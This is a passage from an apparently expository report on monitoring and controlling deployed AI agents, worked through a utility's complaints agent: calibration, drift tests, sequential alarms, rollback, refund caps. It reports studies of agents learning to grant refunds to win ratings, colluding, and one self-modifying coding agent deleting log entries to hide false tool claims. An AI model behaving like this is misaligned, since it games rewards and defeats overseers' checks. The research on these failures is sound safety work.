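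Predictions for agents are at an earlier stage. *Agent psychometrics* (2026) sets out a demanding test for coding agents, in which a predictor trained on three benchmarks has to forecast results on a fourth. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026) finds that tasks can be reliably ranked by difficulty before any agent attempts them, but only within familiar benchmarks. Transferring the predictions to unseen benchmarks is still an open problem.

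*Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* also warns that the area under the curve can be misleading when researchers pool results from several agents. Suppose one agent has a 90% chance of success on every task and another has a 10% chance. A predictor given the agent's identity but no information about the tasks would score 0.90. Zhou and colleagues avoid this problem by scoring each model separately.

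A company might settle for predicting which of several agents will do best on unfamiliar work. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026), which draws on fourteen studies of one industrial benchmark, proposes judging a benchmark by how closely its ranking of agents matches their ranking on tasks outside the benchmark. It says the evidence so far is too limited to confirm the proposal.

### Leaving unfamiliar letters to a clerk

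The company doesn't need an accurate error rate for unfamiliar letters if the agent can recognise them and pass them to a clerk. A detector gives each letter a score $s(x)$ for how familiar it looks, or for how likely the agent is to handle it correctly, and the agent abstains if the score is below a threshold $t$. A higher threshold usually means fewer errors but more work for the clerks. Two quantities describe the trade-off:

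$$c(t)=P\big(s(x)\ge t\big),\qquad r(t)=P\big(\text{error}\mid s(x)\ge t\big).$$

The coverage $c$ is the share of letters the agent handles, and $r$ is its error rate on those letters. Suppose the agent would make 300 errors if it handled 10,000 letters by itself.

| Letters the agent handles | Errors it makes | Error rate on those letters |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 300 | 3.0% |
| 9,000 | 120 | 1.3% |
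| 7,000 | 50 | 0.7% |

If the clerks make no errors, handing them the agent's first 1,000 letters prevents 180 errors, or one for every five or six letters. Handing over the next 2,000 prevents only 70, or one for every 29. If the scores were unrelated to errors, the error rate would stay at 3% wherever the company set the threshold.

The company could base the score on how familiar a request is or on how likely the agent is to handle it correctly. These can differ, because the agent may easily handle an unfamiliar request for a bill in larger print but get a familiar type of refund wrong. Detectors of unfamiliar inputs also raise many false alarms when such inputs are rare. If 120 of 10,000 letters are of new kinds, and a detector flags 90% of them and 5% of the others, it flags 108 new letters and 494 familiar ones. The clerks then handle 602 letters, and the agent still handles the other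 12 new ones.

A detector has to learn what is unfamiliar mostly from familiar examples, which limits what anyone can guarantee about it. Suppose last year's letters were all between 100 and 500 words long, and the developers consider only detectors that flag every letter above a single cut-off or every letter below it. Flagging letters above 500 words works perfectly if the unfamiliar ones are all longer, and flagging letters below 100 words works perfectly if they are all shorter, but the developers can't tell from last year's letters which detector to choose. Allowing two cut-offs would cover both cases, but letters can be unusual in many ways besides length.

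In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), Fang and colleagues call the detection of unfamiliar inputs learnable if some procedure, given enough familiar examples, gets as close as one likes to the best available detector, whatever the unfamiliar inputs turn out to be. They prove that in one basic setting, where familiar and unfamiliar inputs never overlap, detection is learnable only if the developers' set of candidate detectors contains every possible detector, except perhaps the one that flags everything, a condition that no practical set meets.

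Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, consider such results very pessimistic, given that detection works reasonably well in practice. The usual definition of learnability requires one number of examples to be enough for every possible situation. If the number may depend on the situation, detection becomes learnable in several cases where it wasn't under the usual definition, and Garov and Chaudhuri give procedures that work in those cases. However, the company still might not know in advance whether 10,000 letters are enough for its situation.

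### Does a language model know when it is likely to fail?

The company could also have the model report its confidence in each answer. If the model reported low confidence on exactly the letters it got wrong, the company wouldn't need a separate detector. Current models are far from this, though their confidence often gives some indication of which answers are wrong.

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) had models estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 programming tasks before trying it. Every model overestimated its success rate, but most were better than chance at predicting which tasks they could solve. *Confidence Before Answering* (2026) describes an extreme case of overconfidence, in a small model that answered only 14% of mathematics questions correctly. Its calibration error was 77 percentage points, which means its stated confidence was typically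 about 90%.

A company can still use overconfident scores if it corrects them. If clerks find that the assistant is right 70% of the time when it states 95% confidence, they can read 95% as 70%. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), a correction of this kind reduced the calibration error of four models' stated confidence from 16–27 points to about 3 points or less. The stated confidence also helped predict when a model would decline to answer.

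The correction is useful only if the scores vary with accuracy. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026) found no correlation between stated confidence and accuracy when instruction-tuned models answered scientific questions. The models gave the same few high scores whether they were right or wrong. The two studies may not conflict, because they used different models and questions, but the company would have to check which result applied to its own assistant.

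A model's confidence in a single prediction is more informative than its general confidence in its skill at a task. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) asked models to rate their skill at a task from its description, and the ratings were comparatively unreliable. Predictions about individual cases were often badly calibrated too, but on many tasks more extreme predictions were more accurate, which can help decide when to abstain. The study also found that a model could predict one fact well and another badly from the same data set, so good results on questions about tariffs would be weak evidence of good results on questions about refunds.

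All of this becomes less reliable when the kind of question changes. *Confidence Before Answering* tested separate models that estimate whether an answer is right, and probes that read a model's internal state. Both could improve calibration on the kind of question they were trained on, but the improvement didn't consistently carry over to programming and factual questions. The paper's own method, which trains a model to state its confidence before it answers, generally did well across the types of task in the paper.

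*CALIBER* (2026) trained models of two sizes on mathematics problems alone to give their confidence both before and after reasoning. Calibration was also better on difficult science questions and trivia than with the best method that used a single confidence. The paper treats SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, separately as a more extreme change from the training problems, and acknowledges that calibration on unfamiliar questions remains challenging.

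One method of estimating confidence can do better than another on familiar questions but worse on new ones. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) estimates confidence from agreement between answers, without anyone having to mark them. When the language of the questions changed, its main version had a calibration error of 8 points, against 14 for the probabilities the model assigned to its own words. Another version was well calibrated on familiar questions, but did worse than those raw probabilities when the type of mathematics changed. The method's statistical guarantee needs few assumptions about the data, but it no longer holds once the mix of questions changes.

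Training a model to be better calibrated can also make it perform worse. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) identifies overconfidence as the main failure and proposes a training method that still worked well when the questions changed. One competing method slightly raised the models' average score on five standard language tests when the training and test questions were similar, but lowered it by 21 percentage points when they weren't.

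For the electricity company, confidence is therefore more useful for deciding which letters a clerk should see first than for predicting an error rate. Suppose the company lets the agent handle every letter with a confidence above 90%, because the error rate on such letters was 0.7% last year. After a new tariff comes in, letters with lower confidence may still contain more errors, while the error rate above the threshold rises to 5%. The confidence scores may not show this increase, but clerks could detect it by checking the agent's work on a random sample of letters above the threshold. At an error rate of 5%, a sample of 100 letters would contain at least one error more than 99% of the time.

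## What changes when the system goes on learning, and how is it watched?

Clerks who check a random sample of the agent's work can notice when a new tariff leads to more errors. Their task is harder if the agent itself keeps changing, because an error rate measured in January may no longer apply in June.

### Four ways a tested system becomes a different one

A developer can update a model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine its output. An agent can store memories, such as notes on past complaints, and read them when it handles new complaints. A supplier can replace the model. Users and surroundings can also change in response to the system, as when customers discover that mentioning a lawyer brings a larger refund.

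In the error-rate formula, $r=\sum_x p(x)e(x)$, new weights, new memories and a replacement model all change $e(x)$, the chance of an error on a given input. Customers who adapt to the agent change $p(x)$, the mix of inputs, even if the software stays the same. The company knows when it retrains a model, but it may not know when its supplier replaces one. AISI's tests showed that successive models can behave quite differently. New memories are perhaps the easiest change to overlook, because the model and the code stay the same and nobody has decided to alter anything.

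*Scaling AI with Adaptive Governance* (Lanzolla, Pagani and Tucci, 2026) divides AI systems into those that are static and those that learn in use. It recommends rules and validation tests for both, and additional checks on outcomes for systems that learn. It counts many generative models as static because they don't update during use. But an agent built on a static model can still learn by taking notes, so the company should classify the whole system.

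### Learning from distorted data

A system that learns from the results of its own decisions gets results only from the cases where it acted. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) analyzes this problem in software that uses crime records to decide where to send police. Officers find crime in the places they visit, their findings go into the records, and the software then sends more officers to the same places.

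The model is an urn with red balls for district A and black balls for district B. Each day an officer draws a ball to decide where to go and puts it back. If she finds a crime there, she adds another ball of that colour. Suppose she has a 10% chance of finding a crime on a visit to A and an 11% chance in B. If a share $x$ of the balls is red, the expected share of red among new balls is

$$\frac{0.10\,x}{0.10\,x+0.11\,(1-x)}.$$

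When the urn holds equal numbers of each colour, 47.6% of new balls are red, which matches district A's share of the crime. But once red balls make up 47.6% of the urn, only 45.2% of new balls are red, and the share keeps falling. Ensign and colleagues prove that the officer eventually goes to district B practically all the time. If the two districts have equal crime rates, the urn settles at a random split that depends on the balls it started with, so the records never show that the rates are equal.

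Reports from residents reduce the distortion, because they arrive whether or not an officer is there. Suppose the crime rate is 10% in district A and 20% in the other district, and the records give equal weight to residents' reports and officers' findings. By the formula in the paper, district A ends up with 27% of the visits, although it has a third of the crime.

The remedy is to discount incidents found in places that officers visit often. If they go to A on 90% of days, the software should discard 90% of the incidents they find there. Giving each incident a smaller weight would have the same effect, and is another use of importance weighting. In a simulation with data from Oakland, California, the uncorrected urn sent every patrol to the busier of two districts, although sending 56.7% there would have matched that district's share of the crime. The corrected urn came close to that share.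 But the simulation assumed that officers and residents record crime at its true rate, and Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that the correction might fail otherwise.

The electricity company could create the same loop with its own audits. If it mainly audited the kinds of letter in which it had already found errors, and treated the resulting counts as error rates, it would soon have hardly any evidence about the other kinds. It can avoid this by auditing letters at random, or by weighting each result according to how likely the auditors were to pick that letter.

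Learning can also go wrong when the data vary too little. Adaptive controllers, introduced in the 1970s and 1980s, keep re-estimating how a machine responds and adjust their commands to suit. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) describes a failure called bursting, in which such a controller works well for a long time, suddenly makes the machine oscillate, and then settles down. While the machine runs steadily, its signals don't contain enough information to determine every number in the controller's model, much as early data in the epidemic model determined only the difference between two quantities. The estimates therefore drift until control breaks down. The resulting oscillation provides varied data, which improves the estimates and steadies the machine.

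Williams and Yampolskiy say that designers could not predict bursting, because it happened only when the controller was running the real plant. Months of smooth operation would have been poor evidence of safety, since the drift built up during those months. Engineers later learned to plan for bursting and developed safeguards that make it less common.

### What agents learned from their own experience

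The company should probably worry most that a complaints agent with a memory will learn the wrong lesson from a success. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) simulated 100 rounds of customer service with an agent that stored its past cases, and gave it ten test requests every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it suddenly became much less safe. According to the logs, it had granted an unreasonable refund between rounds 50 and 60 and received a high rating, after which it treated refunds as a way to earn high ratings. Ten requests are too few to measure an error rate, but the test at round 50 gave no warning of the change.

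The researchers also let a coding agent write down strategies while it solved ordinary software problems for three rounds. When the agent was given these notes, its refusal rate for harmful code requests fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the share of attacks that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%, even though nobody had tampered with the notes. Telling the agent to treat its memories as references instead of rules raised the refusal rate to only 66.9%.

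Other kinds of self-improvement had similar effects. Shao and colleagues found that the safety of models trained on problems they had generated themselves declined gradually over 200 training steps. In another test, a program searched for the best way to organise an agent's work on programming tasks. The winning arrangement seemed harmless, since the agent only wrote three answers and combined them, but its refusal rate fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. The combining step tended to favour the most detailed answer, even if the details were harmful.

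An agent can also become less competent if its recent cases are too easy. *Alignment Tipping Process* (Han, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) gave models a choice between solving mathematics problems directly and paying more to use a coding tool. The models remembered up to five easy problems, which they could usually solve without the tool, and then faced hard ones. One model, trained to use the tool when appropriate, used it on 57.3% of hard problems at first and on 17.2% after five easy ones. Its accuracy fell from 59.2% to 45.2%.

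The percentages are consistent with a test of 157 hard problems, which would mean this model solved about 22 fewer than before. The version without that training solved only seven fewer, which could easily be chance. In a separate eight-agent game, Han and colleagues found that collusion spread when two or four participants were enough to make it beneficial. When six or eight were needed, early failures deterred the other agents.

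Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, tested whether irrelevant memories affect an agent's actions. In one of their 105 scenarios, an agent remembers that its user skims novels, and must choose between a quick and a thorough check before merging a large product catalogue. Across the eight models tested, such memories pushed between 38% and 83% of the critical settings towards a worse value, compared with 5% to 12% for neutral memories.

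The researchers refined the scenarios to produce as much drift as possible, so these percentages don't estimate how often this happens in ordinary use. When they swapped memories between scenarios, so that the wording no longer matched the task, the effect shrank to 85% of its original size in one model and 41% in another. That is good evidence that the effect doesn't depend entirely on carefully chosen words.

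Some memories were right when the agent stored them but have since become false. The company's agent could, for example, write to a customer at the address she left last year. *From Recall to Forgetting* (2026) tests whether agents stop using such information and reports that 11 of 14 systems scored lower as their histories grew longer and contained more changes, with one memory system falling from 69 to 46 points. Summaries can introduce errors too. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) describes how repeated summarising can exaggerate a preference. A note that a customer likes email might eventually become an instruction never to telephone her.

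A system that rewrites its own code can interfere with the measurements used to judge it. The Darwin Gödel Machine is an experimental program that keeps an archive of coding agents and tries to produce better ones from them. According to *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (2026), a language model reads the log of a task that an agent failed and proposes a general improvement. A coding agent then implements it, and the new version takes a test of ten tasks, followed by a longer one if it does well enough. *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) describes an attempt to stop agents from claiming to have used tools that they hadn't used. One version kept making false claims but scored highly because it had removed the log entries that the check needed to detect them, despite instructions to leave those entries alone.

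### From logging to rollback

Monitoring starts with a log in which the company should record, for each complaint, the version of the model, its instructions, the memories it read, the actions it took and any human decision. Without these details, the company can't tell whether errors increased because of a new model, a new memory or different letters. Lanzolla and colleagues report that the audit trail for market surveillance at the stock exchange Nasdaq includes the original alert, the data behind it, the human decision and any later adjustment to the model. The Darwin Gödel Machine is a good reason to keep the log where the agent can't edit it.

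The next step is to audit samples from the log to estimate an error rate. Lanzolla and colleagues describe a lender that ran each new model on 100 existing client files before launch, compared its recommendations with those of the managers who knew the clients, and continued to review samples periodically afterwards. The later reviews matter because the first sample is small. Even if all 100 files were free of errors, the error rate could still be as high as 3% by the rule of three.

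A drift test compares recent inputs with those from the period when the company measured the error rate. It can be as simple as counting how many letters mention a new tariff. To detect changes that nobody thought to count, the company can check how well a classifier tells last year's letters from this month's. These tests take little work because nobody has to judge whether a reply was right.

When the supplier offers a new model, the company can first run it in shadow mode, where it processes real letters but its replies and payments aren't sent. If the old and new versions choose different actions on 60 of 1,000 letters, clerks can check those 60 to learn which version makes more wrong decisions. They won't find cases where both versions make the same mistake. Shadow mode also can't show how customers would respond to the new version, so it misses the feedback that version would cause.

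A staged release, in which the new version handles a small share of real letters, protects best against large increases in the error rate. Suppose 1,000 letters arrive every day (the numbers are again illustrative), and the new version gets 5% of them for ten days. If its error rate is 5%, it makes about 25 errors instead of the 500 that a full release would cause. But if its error rate has only doubled from 1% to 2%, clerks will find about ten errors where they expected five, which is too small a difference to detect reliably.

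Rollback means returning to the earlier version. An agent with a memory needs its old memories restored as well as its old software, so the company has to save copies of both. The supplier may have withdrawn the old model, and a rollback can't undo letters already sent or payments already made. Staff should also practise the procedure, as Knight Capital's failed rollback showed.

The company can make a learning agent easier to monitor by letting it learn offline. *What it takes to control AI by design* recommends separate feedback loops for a stable mode and an adaptive one. The company could apply this by freezing the agent that deals with customers while a copy learns from the same cases. The copy would take over only after passing the tests, the shadow run and the staged release. The agent would learn more slowly, but each test result would apply to a fixed version.

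### A change in inputs is not a change in errors

A drift test can raise an alarm when nothing is wrong. For example, many more customers may ask for large-print bills after a newspaper mentions them, and the agent may handle every request correctly. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, call such a shift benign and argue that a monitor should raise an alarm only when errors have risen by more than an agreed amount. Otherwise staff waste time on harmless changes and may stop paying attention to alarms.

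A shorter refund deadline from the regulator or a bad memory can also raise the error rate without any change in the letters. A drift test would miss both problems, so the company can use it to decide where to look but needs marked cases to know whether errors have increased.

It would be a mistake, however, to ignore drift until errors appear.

### Checking every day without raising false alarms

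Suppose clerks audit 50 letters a day, the usual error rate is 1%, and the company raises an alarm whenever a day's sample contains three or more errors. If the error rate stays the same, the chance of a false alarm is only 1.4% on any given day, but the chance of at least one over 100 days is about 75%. A test designed to be used once is therefore unreliable when people repeat it until they get an alarm.

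A sequential test avoids this problem by accumulating evidence in a way that allows for constant checking. The simplest is a likelihood-ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. Suppose the company wants to detect a rise in the error rate from 1% to 2%. Its evidence starts at 1. After each audited letter, it multiplies the evidence by the probability of the result at a 2% error rate, divided by the probability at 1%:

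$$\text{error: }\frac{0.02}{0.01}=2,\qquad \text{no error: }\frac{0.98}{0.99}\approx0.990.$$

If the error rate is still 1%, the average multiplier is $0.01\times2+0.99\times(0.98/0.99)=1$. The evidence then behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with €1 and plays only fair games. His chance of ever holding €20 is at most one in 20, since otherwise he could expect to make a profit by stopping at €20. The company can therefore check its evidence after every letter and raise an alarm when it reaches 20, with at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm.

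To see how quickly the test detects a real rise, suppose the error rate doubles to 2% on the day the test starts. The logarithm of the evidence then grows by an average of

$$0.02\ln 2+0.98\ln\frac{0.98}{0.99}\approx0.00391$$

per audited letter. It has to reach $\ln 20\approx2.996$, which takes about

$$\frac{2.996}{0.003914}\approx765\text{ letters}.$$

With 1,000 letters a day and 5% audited, clerks mark 50 a day, so this takes about 15 days. By then the agent has made about 300 errors. Half would have happened at the old rate, and the clerks have seen only about 15 of the 300. Auditing 10% of letters would halve both the delay and the number of errors.

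The figure of 765 is based on average growth. A run of early errors could make the actual delay much shorter, and a run of good luck could make it much longer. The true average is a little higher than 765, because the evidence can cross the threshold of 20 only on an error, which usually takes it somewhat past 20. The calculation also assumes that clerks mark letters immediately, recognise every error, and choose letters independently at random.

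The test also assumes that the company knows both error rates. If errors rise to only 1.2%, the evidence tends to shrink and the test will probably never raise an alarm. In practice, the company knows the original rate only from a sample, and if that rate was really 1.5%, the 5% limit on false alarms no longer holds.

The most convenient assumption is that the test starts on the day of the change. If it had already run for 100 days at a 1% error rate, its evidence would typically have fallen below one in a million and would need months to recover. Podkopaev and Ramdas mention a solution, which is to keep starting new tests and raise an alarm when any of them reaches the threshold. The company might start one every morning, but the 5% limit applies to each test separately, so false alarms will eventually happen, and the company has to choose how often it can tolerate them.

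The main method in Podkopaev and Ramdas doesn't require the company to know the error rates. It calculates an upper limit for the old rate from the original test sample and a lower limit for the new rate from the audits, updating the lower limit after every label. It raises an alarm when the lower limit exceeds the upper one by more than the agreed tolerance. For instance, if clerks found 40 errors in 4,000 letters before release, the method allows for the possibility that the old rate was as high as 1.4%. The chance of a false alarm stays below the chosen level whatever form the change takes, but the company usually needs more labels than it would if it knew both rates.

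### When labels are late or missing

The right answer may not be known for weeks, because a customer has to receive the reply and object to it. If every label in the example arrived 30 days late, the alarm would come after about 45 days, when the agent had already made about 900 errors. A sequential test still works with late labels, but it doesn't remove the delay. The company could ask clerks for a provisional judgement the same day, then correct it when the customer responds.

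Missing labels cause a different problem if they aren't missing at random. Customers who receive too small a refund may complain, while those who receive too much probably won't. If the company learned about errors only from complaints, it could conclude that the agent was becoming more accurate when it was just giving larger refunds. A random audit avoids this bias, provided clerks mark every letter in the sample, including those that are hard to judge.

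An AI judge can help if clerks check some of its work. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) combine a few human labels with many machine labels in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*. Suppose an AI judge finds errors in 4.2% of a month's replies. On 1,000 replies that clerks also marked, the judge found 40 errors and the clerks found 25, so the judge overstated the error rate by 1.5 percentage points. Subtracting this gives a corrected estimate of 2.7%. The corrected estimate is right on average however bad the judge is, but a poor judge makes it less precise.

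Zhang and colleagues tested their method on a small language model that answered questions, with one human label and 15 unlabelled questions at each step. From step 200 they added questions that the model couldn't answer. The average error rate since the start passed the permitted level at step 280. The monitor that used only human labels raised an alarm at about step 530. The combined method raised one at about step 500, or about step 450 with the strongest judge. The gains are modest, and the tests allowed a false-alarm probability of 25%, which would be high for a company that had to suspend its agent at every alarm.

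Other methods use no labels. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) proposes a test that tracks signs of rising error rather than any change in the inputs. Such methods must assume that a model's predictions about its own errors remain reliable, and Zhang and colleagues point out that this is difficult to check. In their experiment with increasingly noisy pictures, a monitor without labels never raised an alarm, though the two monitors with human labels did. A label-free monitor could still give the company an early hint of trouble, but the absence of an alarm would be weak evidence that errors had not increased.

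### Adjusting the system instead of raising an alarm

Adaptive conformal inference responds to errors by making a system more cautious. It builds on conformal prediction, in which a system gives a set of possible answers instead of one. Suppose a company uses software to forward each letter to one or more of its ten departments, and wants the right department to be among them 90% of the time. The software scores how badly each department fits the letter. Using past letters, the company finds a cutoff such that 90% of the correct departments scored at or below it, then forwards each new letter to every department that does the same. This meets the 90% target if new letters are like the old ones, but may not otherwise.

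Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, adjust the cutoff after every case. Let $\alpha$ be the target miss rate, here 10%, and $\alpha_t$ the miss rate the software uses to set the cutoff for letter $t$. Let $\text{err}_t$ be 1 if the right department was left out and 0 if it was included. The update rule is

$$\alpha_{t+1}=\alpha_t+\gamma(\alpha-\text{err}_t).$$

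With a step size $\gamma$ of 0.005, the value that Gibbs and Candès use, a miss lowers $\alpha_t$ by 0.0045, and the software forwards the next letter more widely. A success raises it by 0.0005. Nine successes therefore cancel one miss, which matches the target rate of one miss in ten. With a larger step, the sets adapt faster to change but fluctuate more.

The rule guarantees that after $T$ letters

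$$\left|\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\text{err}_t-\alpha\right|\le\frac{\max\{\alpha_1,1-\alpha_1\}+\gamma}{T\gamma}.$$

If $\alpha_t$ falls below zero, the software forwards the letter to every department, so it can't miss, and $\alpha_t$ rises. If $\alpha_t$ goes above one, the software forwards the letter to no department, so it must miss, and $\alpha_t$ falls. This keeps $\alpha_t$ in or near the range from zero to one, so its rises after successes and falls after misses must nearly cancel. The proof requires no assumption about the letters, so the guarantee holds even if they change completely.

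In the example, the right-hand side is $181/T$. The miss rate is therefore guaranteed to be within about 18 percentage points of the target after 1,000 letters, and within about 1.8 points after 10,000. The method often does better. Gibbs and Candès used it to predict how much share prices would fluctuate, and it stayed close to its 90% target through the 2008 financial crisis, when a fixed cutoff failed badly for the mortgage company Fannie Mae.

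The guarantee covers only the average over time. The software could miss the right department for every letter about a death, as long as it did well enough on bills. It could also meet the target by sending nine letters in ten to every department and the tenth to none, which would be useless. The method also requires the company to find out the right department after each letter. The company can forward a letter to three departments to be safe, but it can't pay three different amounts of compensation, so the method suits sorting letters better than the agent's final decisions.

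### Rules for planned changes

Regulators must sometimes decide whether to approve a system that its maker intends to change. In the United States, a manufacturer normally needs a new review from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it makes a significant change to a medical device. Since December 2022, the law has allowed the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan together with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without applying again.

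In its guidance for AI devices, finalised in December 2024, the FDA asks manufacturers to describe the changes they plan, set out how they will develop, test and introduce them, and assess their benefits and risks. For a sepsis model, the plan might allow retraining on each hospital's patients if the new version matches the old one on a fixed set of test cases. The device must keep its intended use, so the manufacturer couldn't turn the model into a tool for diagnosing cancer under the same plan.

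The EU AI Act takes a similar approach to AI systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that assess creditworthiness. Under Article 43, a substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment, which checks whether the system meets the Act's requirements. For systems that go on learning, changes don't count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and documented them at the first assessment. Article 15 also requires providers to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence the system's later inputs, which is the kind of loop Ensign and colleagues modelled.

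Providers don't have to meet these duties yet. An amending law, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists, including credit assessment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. The electricity company's complaints agent probably isn't a high-risk system, so the company would have to decide for itself which changes to allow.

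Both sets of rules work best when the maker can describe a change beforehand, as with retraining on new patients' records. It is much harder to describe what an agent will learn from its own cases. The operators of the service agent in Shao and colleagues' experiment could not have listed "grants refunds to get high ratings" among the planned changes. But they could have committed to testing the agent every ten rounds and restoring its earlier memory if it failed, which would have caught the change at round 60.

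## How can a system be controlled when its error rate is unknown?

Audits and alarms help the company only with errors the agent has already made. To limit the damage beforehand, it needs measures that work even if the agent fails far more often than anyone expects.

### What preventive control requires

Manheim and Homewood's two means of control, limits set beforehand and human judgement in real time, both have strict requirements. A human judge needs to understand what the system is doing and have time to step in. Nobody can supervise a car's fuel injection, because it works too fast. Language models that change code in a complicated program are hard to supervise because even the program's developers often can't tell what a change will do.

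Without a human judge, engineers have to formally describe every relevant system and every situation in which the limits must apply, as they routinely do for fuel injection. Manheim and Homewood trace this requirement to control theory work by Kalman (1960) and Lin (1974), and conclude from it that controlling a system depends on knowing how it works and getting enough feedback from it. If the context changes or nobody constrains what the system can do, they write, designing controls to limit failures "will be impossible".

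A company can enforce some limits on an AI agent without knowing how often the agent errs. Suppose the agent settles customer complaints. To guarantee that it settles every complaint properly, the company would need something like controllability in Kalman's sense, which means that suitable inputs can move a system from any state to any other. Preventing the agent from paying out more than €200 at a time requires much less. Payment software can reject larger amounts whatever the complaint contained and however the model interpreted it. A fuse protects a house in the same way, although its maker doesn't know which appliances people will plug in.

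The argument therefore shows that nobody can guarantee correct behaviour in an open setting, but people may still be able to limit the harm. Manheim and Homewood's own wording allows for this, because a company can constrain an agent's actions without constraining its customers' letters. As the fuse shows, people can design a control against an error without expecting that particular error, but they have to know how it could cause harm. Manheim and Homewood doubt that people can know this for the most advanced systems, which may create risks that nobody has imagined.

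### Three factors in the expected loss

Srivastava and Sah's formula separates what the company can limit from what it can't. For a single decision,

$$E[\text{loss}]=P(F)\times P(H\mid F)\times E[S\mid H],$$

where $F$ is a failure, $H$ is harm and $S$ is the size of the harm. If the agent decides to pay the wrong person, that is a failure. It becomes harm only if the payment goes through, and the size of the harm is the amount the company can't recover. If 4% of decisions are failures, half of those go through and the average loss is €30, the expected loss is €0.60 per decision. (The company's numbers are still illustrative.)

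The formula assumes that only failures cause harm, and that the degree of automation doesn't affect how often the system fails. Srivastava and Sah acknowledge that the second assumption can be wrong, for instance because automated systems handle more cases, and therefore more unusual ones. Customers might also make more false claims once they learn that no clerk reads their letters.

The company doesn't know $P(F)$ for unfamiliar letters, but no probability can exceed 1. Setting it to 1 gives

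$$E[\text{loss}]\le P(H\mid F)\times E[S\mid H].$$

If no payment can exceed €50, the expected loss from wrong payments is at most €50 per decision. If at least half of all failures are also certain to be stopped, the expected loss is at most €25.

Size is usually the easier of the two factors to limit, because a program can compare an amount with a cap. The chance that a failure causes harm is harder to limit if a clerk has to catch the failures, since the company rarely knows how often the clerk misses unfamiliar ones. A fixed rule can be more dependable. If the payment system sends refunds only to the bank account the customer paid from, the agent has almost no chance of paying a stranger, even if it tries every time.

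Srivastava and Sah also use the formula to argue that if a highly automated system lets most failures through, its operator should spend more on controls and less on improving the model. This doesn't follow from the formula. Cutting $P(F)$ by one percentage point saves $0.01\times P(H\mid F)\times E[S\mid H]$, so a better model is worth most when nearly every failure gets through. Cutting $P(H\mid F)$ by one point saves $0.01\times P(F)\times E[S\mid H]$, so better controls are worth most when failures are common. Controls may still be the better investment, because the first controls are often cheap and the company can check how a cap handles unfamiliar letters more easily than how a new model does.

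### A limit on refunds

Suppose the company lowers the agent's cap to €50 per refund. The payment system also stops after every 200 refunds until staff have reviewed them. If $r$ is the share of refunds that are wrong, the most the company can lose between reviews, in euros, is

$$r\times200\times50\;\le\;200\times50=10{,}000.$$

The company loses at most €100 if 1% of the refunds are wrong, €1,000 if 10% are wrong, and €10,000 if all of them are wrong. The €10,000 limit holds even if the supplier replaces the model without notice or fraudsters discover a phrase that always gets a refund.

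This guarantee requires the company to enforce the cap outside the model. A €50 cap that exists only in the agent's instructions is no more reliable than the model. The payment system should also count the refunds, and the agent must have no way to reset the counter. A single counter has to cover every copy of the agent, because 20 copies with separate counters could together lose €200,000. It must also count refunds rather than complaints, or the agent could pay €50 ten times on one complaint.

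The €10,000 cap limits only the losses from mistaken refunds. The complaints agent also sends letters and closes cases, which can cause other losses. It might promise compensation that a court would make the company pay, or reveal the estranged wife's new address. It might also wrongly refuse a refund, which harms the customer and which no cap on payments can prevent.

The limit also covers only one interval between reviews. If the agent makes 10,000 refunds a year, there are 50 intervals, and it could lose €500,000 if the reviewers never noticed an error. Reviewing after every 100 refunds would halve the possible loss per interval, but the yearly maximum would stay the same unless the reviewers found the errors and acted on them.

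### Other limits and what they cost

The company could replace letters with a form on which customers choose a type of complaint and enter dates and amounts. It could then test the agent much as it tests the invoice reader, but customers couldn't explain a problem that the form's designers hadn't foreseen.

A compromise is to let a model read the customer's letter but pass on only a few fields, such as one of six complaint types and an amount of up to €50. A fixed program then uses these fields to decide whether to pay the customer. Customers can still write anything, but the only possible errors in the fields are a wrong type and a wrong amount. The company can list these errors without knowing what customers might write, though it still can't predict how often each will happen. The program also can't respond to a death in the family unless one of the six types covers it.

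The company can also use facts from its database to narrow the operating domain, so that nothing has to read the letters first. It might let the agent handle only accounts with a single holder, no debts and a tariff more than six months old. This keeps the agent away from joint accounts without anyone having to recognise a separation in a letter. But clerks then have to handle every complaint about a joint account, however trivial.

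Singapore's guidance on agents relies heavily on restricting permissions. According to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore governance framework for agentic AI launched* (2026), the January version treats limits on an agent's tools, permissions, surroundings and scope of action as the primary defence. The May version, IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), distinguishes what an agent can do (its action-space) from how freely it decides (its autonomy). The company can reduce the agent's action-space without reducing its autonomy. For example, it could let the agent plan its own work but deny it access to addresses, which the mailing system would fill in. The agent then couldn't look up and reveal the wife's address, but it also couldn't tell a customer which address the company has on file. Restrictions are harder to design for agents that operate a computer through its screen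 and keyboard, because they can do almost anything a person could do there.

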